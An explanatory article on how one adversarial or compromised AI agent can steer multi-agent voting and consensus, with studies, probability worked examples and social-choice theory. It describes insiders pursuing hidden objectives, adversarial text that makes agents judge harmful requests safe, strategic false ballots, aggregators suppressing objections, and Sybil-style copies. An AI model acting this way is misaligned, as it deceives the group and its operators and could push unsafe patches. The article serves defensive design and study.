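# Can one AI agent steer a group's decision? Manipulation in multi-agent voting and consensus

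## How groups of AI agents decide, and what one member can do to the result

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that act separately and exchange information. In a multi-agent system of language models, each agent is a large language model (software that takes in text and writes text in reply) with its own instructions and its own vote or answer. One agent might be told to act as a security reviewer and another as a tester. Developers group agents because several attempts at a problem can expose an error in one of them, and because parallel work takes less time. The group must eventually produce a single outcome, called the group decision, such as one diagnosis or one repair to a faulty program. How far one member can steer that decision depends heavily on the procedure that turns the agents' answers into one.

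Developers have often treated the decision procedure as an afterthought. Zhao, Wang and Peng surveyed 52 systems in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) and found that most either let one agent decide for the group or picked the option with the most votes. Systems in 2026 still use variants of the same few procedures.

### Three ways to reach one outcome

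In the simplest procedure, every agent answers the same question without seeing the others' answers, and a program counts the votes. Under a plurality rule, the most common answer wins, even if only two of five agents chose it. A majority rule requires more than half of the agents to agree, and a unanimity rule requires all of them to agree.

Some automated software repair systems use voting. A repair system reads a report of a fault, writes several candidate patches (sets of changes to the code) and has to submit one of them. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) lists patch selection as the last of five phases in this work. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that several entrants to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults from public code repositories, select a patch by majority vote. One entrant, CodeShellAgent, instead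 groups similar patches and takes the patch nearest the middle of the largest group. This still works like a vote, because the number of similar patches decides the result, so an agent that can supply more near-identical patches has more votes.

Agents can also talk until a majority agrees. *ARLArena* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, describes a typical version. An odd number of agents each write a solution alone. If more than half of the solutions match, the group outputs that solution. Otherwise, every agent receives the original question, the distinct candidates and the reasoning from the previous round, and either writes a new solution or backs an existing one. The program checks for a majority after each round, and if there is still none after the last round, it picks one of the final candidates at random. In a closely split group, a saboteur can therefore force a random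 choice just by keeping the others from agreeing, and its own candidate may be among the options.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature that lets agents work in teams. In an example from Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, an app exits after one message, and five agents each investigate a different explanation, try to disprove one another's theories, and record whatever consensus emerges. Anthropic's reason for this design is that an investigator who has explored one theory tends to interpret later evidence in its light, so a theory that survives the other agents' attempts to disprove it is more likely to be right. This seems sensible as long as all five agents are trying to find the fault, but it also means that every agent reads text written by every other agent, which doesn't happen when agents vote independently. *When Does Delegation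 Beat Majority?* (2026) draws the same contrast between parallel and sequential answers, and notes that debating agents can converge on a wrong answer under social pressure, which can happen without an adversary.

The remaining procedure uses an aggregator, an agent or program that turns the answers into one output. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for an API feature, describes a root agent that delegates work to subagents, waits for their results and writes the final answer. In its code review example, one agent looks for correctness errors, another for security problems and a third for missing tests, and the root agent reconciles conflicting findings into one prioritized list. The sample code keeps only the root agent's final message. If the root agent dropped an objection from the security agent, a user running the code unchanged would not find out.

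An aggregator can show readers its inputs. In Microsoft Copilot's Model Council mode, GPT and Claude models research the same question, and Copilot keeps each model's full report and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (Constellation Research, March 2026) calls the mode Council. The summary can still mislead, but readers can check it against the full reports.

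Many systems mix these procedures. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes one design in which agents discuss first and take a majority vote if they cannot agree. Other groups weight each vote by the confidence the agent reports, so a dishonest agent can give its vote more weight by overstating its confidence.

When every member is honest, the procedure that gives the best answers depends on the task. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared voting, consensus and a judge on seven sets of questions, using models from Meta's Llama 3 family. Consensus did best on questions of knowledge, while voting and judging did better on questions of logic. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) cites evidence that debate over several rounds is often less reliable than a simple vote. These results don't show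 which procedure to use when one member is dishonest, because a procedure that is accurate among honest agents can still be easy to manipulate.

### Right answers, preferences and the meaning of manipulation

Some group decisions have a right answer that doesn't depend on what the agents think, such as whether a patch removes a fault or what the result of a sum is. In these cases, manipulation means leading the group away from that answer, and a researcher can measure it by checking the group's decision against the known answer.

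Other decisions are choices between preferences. *Fair Agents* (2026) deals with systems that personalize content on behalf of several stakeholders whose interests conflict. There is no factually correct answer about whose interests should prevail. For such cases, social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, uses "manipulation" more narrowly to mean that a voter misreports its preferences to get an outcome it likes better. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain this way. Few rules are strategyproof, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows for ranked ballots.

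Language models can already gain by misreporting their preferences, at least under simple procedures. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents stated their preferences to a procedure that assigned them partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills first choices first and is well known to reward tactical lists, agents that misreported got better partners than they would have had if everyone had told the truth. In some of these cases, the gain left other agents worse off. Under EADA, a more complicated procedure, few agents gained by misreporting, and misreports often left the agent worse off. It is unclear from the study whether those agents had misunderstood the rules or had tried a strategy that backfired.

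The two kinds of decision also differ in what an observer can detect. If the correct repair is later found, anyone can see which agents voted for a bad one, though not why. A false preference can't be checked this way, because only the agent knows what it prefers. Experimenters get around this by assigning the preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) also computes exactly what the outcome would have been under other ballots, so its test of strategic voting doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the model's explanations.

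Influence is any effect one agent has on the group's decision, whether or not it is intended or harmful. Manipulation is the narrower case in which an agent gains influence through a false ballot, a misleading argument or the misuse of a role. An agent that notices a real flaw in a popular patch and talks four colleagues out of supporting it has strongly influenced the decision without manipulating anyone.

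A strategyproof rule, under which no member can gain by casting a false ballot, still leaves members plenty of influence over the result. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties whose reported preferences shape a model through repeated curation, and proves that neither party can gain from a false report, whatever the other reports. Each party still affects the result through the dynamics of the process. A strategyproof rule is worth having, but it blocks only one means of manipulation, and an agent can still influence the group by arguing well or writing the summary.

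An outside observer cannot easily tell honest argument from manipulation, because the difference depends on what the agent believes. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments because they write the adversary's instructions, but an operator has only the messages and votes to judge by.

### Who the adversary may be

The adversary is the one agent that tries to move the group's decision away from what the group is meant to decide. An honest agent pursues the shared task and reports what it believes or prefers. An adversary can end up in a group in several ways, and its knowledge and powers depend on how it got there.

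An agent in the group may serve another party. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies open systems, in which agents with different owners and private goals must reach a joint outcome and no central authority can instruct them all. Agents that negotiate a shared trip for several travellers would be a mild case. The paper's adversary knows the group's objective and at least part of its message rules. It does not know the other agents' instructions or starting beliefs, or who talks to whom beyond its own neighbours. It cannot rewrite any agent's instructions and can only send messages in its turn, like the others.

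The manipulator may be an ordinary agent that someone has altered from outside. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has access to one member's model and knows nothing about the others. The attacker adds a string of text to the input, tuned so that the known agent gives the wrong answer and sticks to it in the debate that follows. In the main tests, two agents judged whether a harmful request was safe. When the agent under attack (Qwen2) debated a Llama 2 model, both ended up calling the request safe in about 58% of trials. Counting any departure from the correct answer as a success raised the figure for the same pair to 95%. Without an attack, both figures were zero. An attack success rate, the share of trials in which the adversary gets its result, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing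 what counted as a success. The result also depended on the partner, and with a Vicuna model the stricter figure fell to about 8%. These models were small by current standards, and a group of two has no honest majority that could outvote the compromised agent.

Alternatively, the agent may have goals of its own. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an insider that uses the same interface as every other member and behaves plausibly while pursuing a hidden objective, which is to delay or prevent agreement. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), a single insider has the broader aim of making the group's decision worse. In both studies the researchers supplied the hidden objective, so the results help show what such an agent could do but provide little evidence of how often one would arise unprompted.

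An agent with no bad intent can do as much harm as a malicious one if it is wrong and won't change its position. Abedini and colleagues model each agent's next belief as a weighted mix of its starting belief, its current belief and what its neighbours report, with stubbornness as the weight on the starting belief. The equation has no term for intent, so a stubborn agent that is mistaken affects the group in the same way as an equally stubborn liar.

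The control runs of Sun and colleagues, which had no adversary, give a rough idea of how much stubborn agents alone hinder agreement. Four agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each start at a whole number from 0 to 20 and have ten rounds to settle on the same number. Groups of four neutral agents agreed in all 50 runs, after 3.78 rounds on average. When two of the four were stubborn instead, the group agreed in 82% of runs and took 5.52 rounds. Groups that contained the strongest trained attacker agreed in 83% of runs, averaged over all personality mixes. Fifty runs per mix is a small sample, though, and agreement did not fall steadily as stubborn agents were added. Groups with three stubborn agents still agreed in 90% of runs. When the attacker replaced a neutral agent in the mix with two stubborn agents, agreement rose to 96%, possibly because only three agents then had to agree.

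A defence that looks only for malice will miss damage done by honest agents that are wrong. The two cases need different remedies, because new evidence may change an honest agent's position, whereas an adversary can choose when to act and change what it claims.

### What the adversary can use

An adversary has five means of moving the group decision:

- It can cast a false ballot, a vote for something other than what it believes or prefers, because that vote brings the outcome closer to its aim.
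- It can make a persuasive argument that changes the votes of honest agents, and Abedini and colleagues find that a single agent which is stubborn and persuasive enough can take over a group.
- It can occupy a central position, above all that of a hub, through which all messages between the other agents pass.
- It can control the agenda or the summary, and so decide which options the others consider or which of their findings survive into the final answer.
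- It can add extra copies of itself, so that one opinion looks like several independent ones; *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) models a near relative of this, in which two compromised agents in a group of six make matching false claims to create a false consensus.

An adversary can combine persuasion with a false ballot. The false ballot works only if the adversary is pivotal, meaning its vote decides the outcome given all the others. Persuading other agents before the vote can produce a split close enough to make the adversary pivotal.

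### The running example

Suppose a repair system has produced four candidate patches, A, B, C and D, for a faulty program, and five agents must choose one. Four of the agents are honest but may be mistaken, and the fifth is the adversary. Patch A removes the fault. B and C are partial repairs that a reasonable agent could mistake for full ones. D passes the tests the agents can see but leaves a security hole, and the adversary wants the group to choose it.

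If the agents vote alone under a plurality rule and three of the four honest agents choose A, the adversary's vote changes nothing. If the honest agents split two for A and two for D, the adversary casts the deciding vote and D wins three to two. If the agents talk before voting, the adversary can try to produce that split. If the adversary is the aggregator that writes the final recommendation, it may not need any honest agent's vote.

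Suppose instead that all four patches remove the fault safely but differ in how fast the program then runs and how much existing code they change. None of them is a wrong choice, so the agents, acting for different teams, rank them by preference. An adversary that misstates its ranking to get its favourite is still manipulating the vote in the social-choice sense.

Whoever sets up such a group makes choices that can each make it easier or harder for an adversary to steer the decision. They choose how many agents to include, how different the agents are from one another, which voting rule to use, and what majority it requires. They also decide whether the agents discuss before they vote, which agents hear which others, and what the agent that sets the agenda or writes the summary may do. Finally, they decide whether some agents' votes count for more than others', and how to test the whole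 group with an adversary planted in it.

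## Choosing how many agents take part and how different they are

### What one vote is worth

Suppose the choice has narrowed to patch A, which removes the fault, and patch D, which opens a security hole. Five agents vote without talking to each other, and the patch with more votes wins. Each honest agent picks A 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's error makes another's neither more nor less likely.

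If all five agents are honest, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 20.48%, 40.96% and 32.77%, so the group picks A 94.2% of the time. If an adversary that always votes for D replaces one of them, A wins only when at least three of the four honest agents pick it. The group's accuracy drops to 81.9%, slightly above the 80% of one honest agent working alone.

The fifth vote matters only when the other four split two against two, which happens 15.4% of the time. In those cases the adversary makes D win, whereas an honest fifth agent would have voted for A 80% of the time. Multiplying 15.4% by 0.8 gives the loss of 12.3 percentage points. An adversary also does more damage than having no fifth agent, since four honest agents who toss a coin to break ties are right 89.6% of the time.

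In a group of nine, an even split among the other eight is much rarer (4.6%), so the adversary costs less: accuracy falls from 98.0% to 94.4%. In a group of three, both honest agents have to be right, and accuracy falls from 89.6% to 64%. On these assumptions, four extra honest agents roughly pay for one adversary, since nine agents with an adversary do about as well as five without one. (How many members a group needs if it must *guarantee* agreement despite a liar is a different calculation, which depends on the required majority.)

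The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for this. If each voter is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d). With five agents that are each right 80% of the time, a 4–1 majority is right 98.5% of the time and a 3–2 majority only 80% of the time, so the narrow majority is exactly as reliable as a single agent. If one of the five always votes for the wrong patch, the 3–2 figure drops to 73%. An operator who can run a second check should probably use it on the narrow votes.

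Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, generalizes the honest case. It applies to a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as an odd-sized group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If that probability is below one half, the group approaches certain error instead. The theorem's result still holds for large groups with a single adversary, because the adversary's vote changes the outcome only when the others split evenly, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

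The weakest assumption is independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* is in tension with the requirement that each voter be right more often than not. If all five agents read the same misleading bug report, their errors are correlated and independence fails. Looking only at cases with that report could restore independence, but in those cases each agent may well be wrong more often than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified premises, but they keep the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

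### When agents make the same mistakes

If a group's four honest members all run the same model with the same instructions and always give the same answer, the adversary's vote never decides the outcome. The group is right 80% of the time with or without the adversary. But the four copies together are no more accurate than one, and whatever misleads one of them misleads them all. An adversary that could edit the bug report could mislead the whole group without voting.

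Developers usually let a model's answers vary at random from run to run, so copies are nearly, but not perfectly, identical. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no judgment. One was code review, with 357 short programs, 157 of which contained a planted fault that made them fail an official test. Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score with a shared part and a private part, and estimate how strongly two agents' scores correlate. A correlation of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means that agents of equal accuracy err on exactly the same cases. For repeated samples of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Letting a model vote three times and taking the majority made almost no difference. For pairs of openly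 available models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

A correlation of 0.6 changes the jury calculation a lot. The table shows how often the group picks the right patch when each honest agent is still right 80% of the time. The last two columns use Li and Hai's model with a correlation of 0.6.

| Agents in the group | Independent errors, all honest | Independent errors, one adversary | Correlation 0.6, all honest | Correlation 0.6, one adversary |
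|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 83.0% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 77.6% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 81.8% |

In the group of five, the adversary is now pivotal about 11% of the time, down from 15.4%, because the honest agents more often land on the same side. And when they do split, the case tends to be a hard one, on which an honest fifth agent would have been right only about 60% of the time. So the adversary costs the group 6.4 points where it used to cost 12.3. But the group had much less accuracy to lose, and with an adversary in it, it does worse than a single honest agent would. (It still beats picking one of the five at random, which gives 64%, since the operator doesn't know which agent is the adversary.)

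Adding more agents hardly helps when they are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of honest agents would be wrong about 14% of the time, against 6% for five independent ones. The effect depends heavily on the pair of models. Across most of the range that Li and Hai measured for openly available models of different families, a vote among unlimited agents would leave between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the extreme case, in which perfectly correlated models gain nothing from voting.

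Other recent measurements gave similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which at these error rates corresponds to roughly 0.6 on the different scale Li and Hai used. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of effective votes as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of voters and r the average correlation. For the nine models, the result was 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the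 majority of 100 human annotators, and some of the items are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

The number of effective votes measures how much independent information a group has, not how voting power is divided. Nine models worth 2.18 independent opinions still cast nine ballots, and one adversary among them still has only one, but the group is less able to correct itself than nine independent models would be.

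Evidence is mixed on what is perhaps the obvious remedy, using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose at random among the wrong answers. The overlap was higher for models that shared a developer or an architecture. But it was also higher for more accurate models, even when they shared neither, which is a problem for anyone assembling a group from the best models available. After adjusting for capability and type of task, Li and Hai could not distinguish the effect of a shared model family from zero.

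Company names can also be a misleading guide to how different models are. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that better-known models also make similar errors in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

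It's better to measure how much the models' errors overlap than to infer it from labels. An operator of a repair system could have each candidate model judge past patches whose faults later came to light, and see which models fail on different patches. Giving agents different material to read can also help a little, even when they all run on the same model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers at council meetings under three set-ups that gave it different examples and context. Individually, the set-ups were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

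Shared errors are common enough that, on accuracy alone, there is a case for using only the best model. In Kohli's tests, the best model matched or beat the panel of nine on every set of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, even though at least one of them was right on 98.4%. The best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. But these comparisons assume that every model is honest. When one model decides alone, whoever controls it controls the result. A group can therefore be worth using for protection even when it adds little accuracy, provided the same attack doesn't work on every member.

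### Attacks that begin with one known member

Liu and colleagues, whose attacker knows only one member's model, tested how far that proviso holds. On their stricter measure, which counts only trials where both agents call the harmful request safe, pairs that included Qwen2 failed in 0% to 2.5% of trials without an attack. Under attack the rate depended almost entirely on the partner:

| Partner of the known Qwen2 agent | Attack success rate |
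|---|---|
| Vicuna | 7.6% |
| Guanaco | 15.3% |
| Mistral | 20.1% |
| Llama 2 | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 | 96.5% |
| a second Qwen2 | 98.6% |

A second copy of the same model was the worst partner, as one would expect, but Llama 3, which comes from a different company, was almost as bad. A larger partner didn't reliably help either. The attack succeeded in 60.4% of trials with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is ten times the size of the one in the table.

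A partner's resistance to the attack on one task is poor evidence that it will resist on another. When the pair judged whether a film review was positive or negative, the attack succeeded against Qwen2 and Vicuna in 87.5% of trials. Without the attack, 5.8% of results were wrong. An operator would therefore need to test a candidate partner on the decisions the group will make.

Hiding the other members from an attacker who already knew one gave the group little protection. An attacker who knew both models in the pair of Qwen2 and Llama 2 succeeded in 62.2% of trials, only slightly more often than one who knew Qwen2 alone. Attackers who knew neither model did much worse, succeeding in 4.2% and 6.3% of trials in the two pairs that Liu and colleagues tested. But each of those pairs included Vicuna or Guanaco, which also resisted attack fairly well in the main tests, so some of the difference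 may be due to those models.

For larger groups, Liu and colleagues let the agents discuss and then took a majority vote. When they kept one Qwen2 agent and added copies of Llama 3, the success rate fell from 96.5% in a group of two to 64.6% with three agents, 35.4% with six, 22.2% with eleven and 9.4% with 101. One vote in 101 can hardly ever be pivotal, so in most of the remaining successes dozens of other agents must have voted wrongly as well. (How an error travels through a discussion depends on which agents hear which others, and group size alone doesn't settle it.)

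The choice of members could matter more than their number. A group of three models (Qwen2, Guanaco and Vicuna) gave in 7.1% of the time, slightly less often than the group of 101. Adding Vicuna to a group of Qwen2, Llama 3 and Llama 2 cut the attack's success rate from 64.6% to 14.6%. Adding Mistral and Guanaco as well only lowered it to 13.7%.

In one test, adding agents made the group easier to attack. The attacker knew Llama 2, which ran a third of the agents, while Llama 3 and Vicuna ran the rest. The attack succeeded in 57.5% of trials with three agents and 72.5% with fifteen. An operator who adds agents in the same mix of models therefore shouldn't expect a safer group, because the known model's share of the votes stays the same and its copies can fail together. The largest share of votes that rests on any one model is the number to watch. If it approaches half, an attacker who knows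 that model may need little else to steer the decision.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and most had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would behave. Newer models may resist such inputs better. But Kohli found plenty of shared error, even without an attacker, in a panel that included two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

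### When one member votes more than once

All of this assumes that five votes come from five separate participants. Suppose five agents split three for A and two for D. If one of D's supporters can enter two extra copies of itself, D wins four to three. The copies don't have to persuade anyone, and each may look like an ordinary member.

Douceur named this manipulation in *The Sybil Attack*. He shows that without a central authority to vouch for each participant, one participant can always pass as several, except under unrealistic conditions. He wrote about computer networks in which strangers store each other's files, but the argument applies to any group that counts identities.

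Douceur considers the possible substitutes for an authority and shows how each can fail. A group could make each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, but a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If newcomers take the test at different times, one participant can pass it repeatedly under new names. Existing members could instead vouch for new ones, but if two vouchers are enough, two dishonest members can admit as many fake members as they like. Douceur also warns that many systems rely on an authority without noticing it, for example by identifying a machine by its network address, and lose their protection when someone changes how those addresses work.

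A company that starts all five agents itself can easily keep out extra voters. It is the authority, so its program can count one vote from each agent on a fixed list and ignore the rest. This is harder in an open group whose agents belong to different owners. An identity check then has to establish who owns each agent, because an owner can start a second agent much more easily than it can become a second owner. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees with Douceur that only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but points out that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person that each participant gets only one certificate, and has to find and revoke lost and stolen ones. A certificate also doesn't show that two owners use different models.

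If nobody can check identities, the group could instead use a voting rule under which an agent gains nothing by adding copies of itself. Economists call such a rule false-name-proof. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, since voting for the option you like less can never help you, but it isn't false-name-proof, as the 3–2 example shows.

The rules that do qualify make the group less accurate. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) describes the best one for two options when copies are free, among rules that treat both options alike and never punish anyone for voting. An option wins if it gets every vote, and otherwise a coin toss decides, even if the count is 100 to 1. Five honest, independent agents who are each right 80% of the time would choose the right patch 66.4% of the time under this rule, compared with 94.2% under majority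 voting. If one of the five is an adversary, the rule chooses the right patch 49.9% of the time. The adversary needs no copies, because one vote for D is enough to force the coin toss.

A proof in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows why. Suppose a voter can never get a better result by adding an identical copy or by staying at home. The second condition means that adding a copy can't make the result worse for that voter either. So adding a copy changes nothing, and a vote of three against two has to come out the same as a vote of one against one, which is a tie that a rule treating both options alike can break only by chance.

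Bonifacio and Fioravanti restate an earlier theorem of Conitzer's about rules that treat all voters and all options alike and stay safe from a voter who casts extra ballots, even if those ballots differ from one another. The most responsive of these rules draws two options at random, picks the one that every voter prefers, and tosses a coin if the voters disagree. With four patches to choose from, patch A appears in three of the six possible pairs, so it wins only half the time even if all five agents rank it first.

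A group can avoid the lottery if it stops treating the options equally. It could, for example, leave the program unchanged unless every vote is for the new patch. No number of copies could then get D adopted over one honest objection, but a single adversary could block every repair, which may be all it wants. Under the opposite rule, one vote is enough to adopt a patch, so copies again add nothing, but the adversary can install D alone. In general, these rules remove the advantage of having a hundred votes by giving one vote the same power, which makes them a poor choice for a group whose main worry is a single bad member.

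The trade-off improves if extra identities cost something. Wagman and Conitzer assume that each voter gains 1 if its option wins, gets one vote for free, and pays c for every further vote. Their best rule for two options still picks a unanimous choice, and otherwise gives the leading option a winning chance of one half plus c times its lead in votes, up to a maximum of 1. If c is 0.15, an option that leads 3–2 wins 65% of the time. A voter on the losing side that adds two copies turns the count into 3–4 and raises its option's chance from 35% to 65%, but this gain of 0.30 only equals what it paid for the copies. Five honest agents under this rule would be right 86.8% of the time, and four honest agents with one adversary 71.0%, which is 7 to 11 points lower than under plain majority voting. The rule agrees with the majority more often as the group grows, and it becomes majority voting once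 c reaches one half.

This only works if c is realistic, and for AI agents it may not be. What matters is the ratio of cost to gain. One more agent often costs only what it takes to run it, while an adversary that wants a security hole in widely used software might gain a great deal. Members may also share the cost of copies. A rule that withstands such groups too gives a 3–2 lead only a 57.5% chance at the same c, and Wagman and Conitzer show that it doesn't improve with size in the same way. If c is 0.1 and the majority is no larger than two to one, this rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large groups. Where somebody can check identities before the vote, doing so will usually be cheaper than any of these rules.

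## Choosing a voting rule when one agent may cast a false ballot

An agent choosing between two patches can do no better than vote for the one it prefers. The running example has four patches, though, so agents can report more than one name, and the operator has to pick a rule for combining their reports. Five rules come up most often in the research:

- Under plurality, as before, the option with the most votes wins.
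- Under Borda, each agent ranks all the options, an option gets one point from each agent for every option that agent ranks below it, and the highest total wins.
- Under approval, each agent names every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most approvals wins.
- Under instant-runoff, each agent ranks all the options, and the program repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next remaining choice, until one option is left.
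- Under Copeland, the program compares the ranked options two at a time, gives an option one point for every rival that a majority ranks below it and half a point for every tie, and picks the highest total.

Each rule also needs a way to break ties, usually a fixed order of the options. In a group of five, the tie-break often decides the result.

### One false ballot under five rules

Suppose all four patches are safe and the agents rank them by preference. Three agents rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. A Borda ballot gives the patches 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first to last. If every agent votes honestly, A wins with 13 points, B gets 12, C gets 5 and D gets 0.

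Now one of the two agents that prefer B reports B, C, D, A instead. That ballot still gives B 3 points, but it gives A none instead of 2. The totals become A 11, B 12, C 6 and D 1, so B wins even though three of the five agents put A first.

The table shows what the same false ballot does under each rule, assuming that under approval voting, agents approve the top two patches on their ballots.

| Rule | Honest ballots | One agent reports B, C, D, A |
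|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| Borda | A wins 13–12 | B wins 12–11 |
| Approval | A and B tie 5–5 | B wins 5–4 |
| Instant-runoff | A wins with three first places | A wins with three first places |
| Copeland | A wins, beating all three rivals | A wins, beating all three rivals |

Plurality, instant-runoff and Copeland always elect an option that more than half of the agents rank first, so no ballot from either supporter of B could have changed the result. Borda can elect a different option, because it also counts how far down the minority places A. Under approval voting, the agent could have got the same result by approving only B, and that ballot would be hard to call false, since the agent does like B best. Nobody can say what an honest approval ballot is unless the operator tells agents in advance what counts as acceptable.

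Even under Borda, one false ballot can only change the result between patches that are already close. The adversary can't make D win, because every other agent ranks it last. D can get at most 3 points, all from the adversary's ballot, while the other four ballots already give A 11.

The trick also stops working if everyone uses it. If all five agents rank their favourite's main rival last, C gets 10 points, A 9, B 6 and D 5. C wins, although every agent prefers both A and B to it. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) gives an example with four voters and three options in which two voters share the same preferences. Either one alone can get their favourite elected with a false Borda ballot, but if both cast it, their least favourite wins.

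When critics pointed out this weakness, Jean-Charles de Borda replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men", as Menton and Singh (2011) report in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*. An operator who suspects that one of five agents is an adversary can't rely on every agent voting honestly.

Plurality isn't safe either once no option has a majority. Suppose two honest agents vote for A and two for B, ties go to A, and the adversary prefers D, C, B and A, in that order. If it votes for D, A wins on the tie-break, but if it votes for B, B wins 3–2. If A is the only patch that fully removes the fault, the adversary's false vote makes the group choose the wrong patch, and that vote looks the same as the two honest votes for B. Menton and Singh describe a similar case from the Roman senate around AD 105. Pliny the Younger wanted an acquittal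 and persuaded the senate to choose between acquittal, banishment and death in one vote. His supporters were the largest bloc, but those who wanted the death penalty voted for banishment to stop him.

Operators can also end up with Borda without choosing it. Some evaluations ask judges which of two answers is better and fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength and uses the gap between two strengths to predict how often one option beats the other. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) cites a finding that such evaluations implicitly follow the Borda count. A voter can then help a favored option by voting for a weak third option over the favorite's real rival. On the public leaderboards that the paper studies, a voter first has to work out which model wrote which answer. In a repair group that compares patches two at a time, the adversary can skip that step if the patches are labelled.

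### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves

Borda is an easy target, so it is natural to look for a rule that no false ballot can exploit. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that nearly every such search must fail. Their theorem covers any rule that meets four conditions:

- Each voter submits a ranking of the options and may submit any ranking.
- Each combination of ballots produces exactly one winner, and chance plays no part.
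- At least three options can win, each under some combination of ballots.
- No voter is a dictator, that is, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

Under any such rule, in at least one situation, a voter can get a winner it likes better by submitting a false ranking while everyone else votes honestly. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, also list every rule that can't be manipulated this way. Under some of these rules, the same voter's favourite from a fixed list of options always wins. The others have exactly two possible winners, and moving an option up a ballot never hurts it.

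The proof that Menton and Singh outline uses an earlier result by Kenneth Arrow. Suppose that a rule is strategyproof and that A wins. One agent then changes its ballot, but every option that was below A stays below A. Suppose this change made B win. If the agent's true ranking is the old ballot, the change must not benefit it, so B is below A on the old ballot and therefore on the new one too. But then an agent whose true ranking is the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one, which a strategyproof rule doesn't allow. So A must still win.

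A strategyproof rule therefore determines a complete group ranking of the options. We can compare A with B by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each agent's order between them, and seeing which one wins. By the previous step, the result depends only on how the agents order A and B. Arrow's theorem states that with three or more options, a group ranking built from such separate comparisons can be consistent and respect every preference that all agents share only if it copies one agent's ranking, which makes the rule a dictatorship.

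These comparisons are hard to combine into one ranking. If three agents rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking. Borda avoids such cycles by letting the positions of C and D affect the contest between A and B. The agent that cast the false ballot in the running example exploited this.

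The theorem shows that manipulation is possible, but not how often it is possible or how much harm it does. Five agents ranking four options can submit 24^5, or about 8 million, combinations of rankings, and a single manipulable combination would be enough to make the theorem true. When manipulation does change the result, the new winner may be almost as good for the group as the old one, or better.

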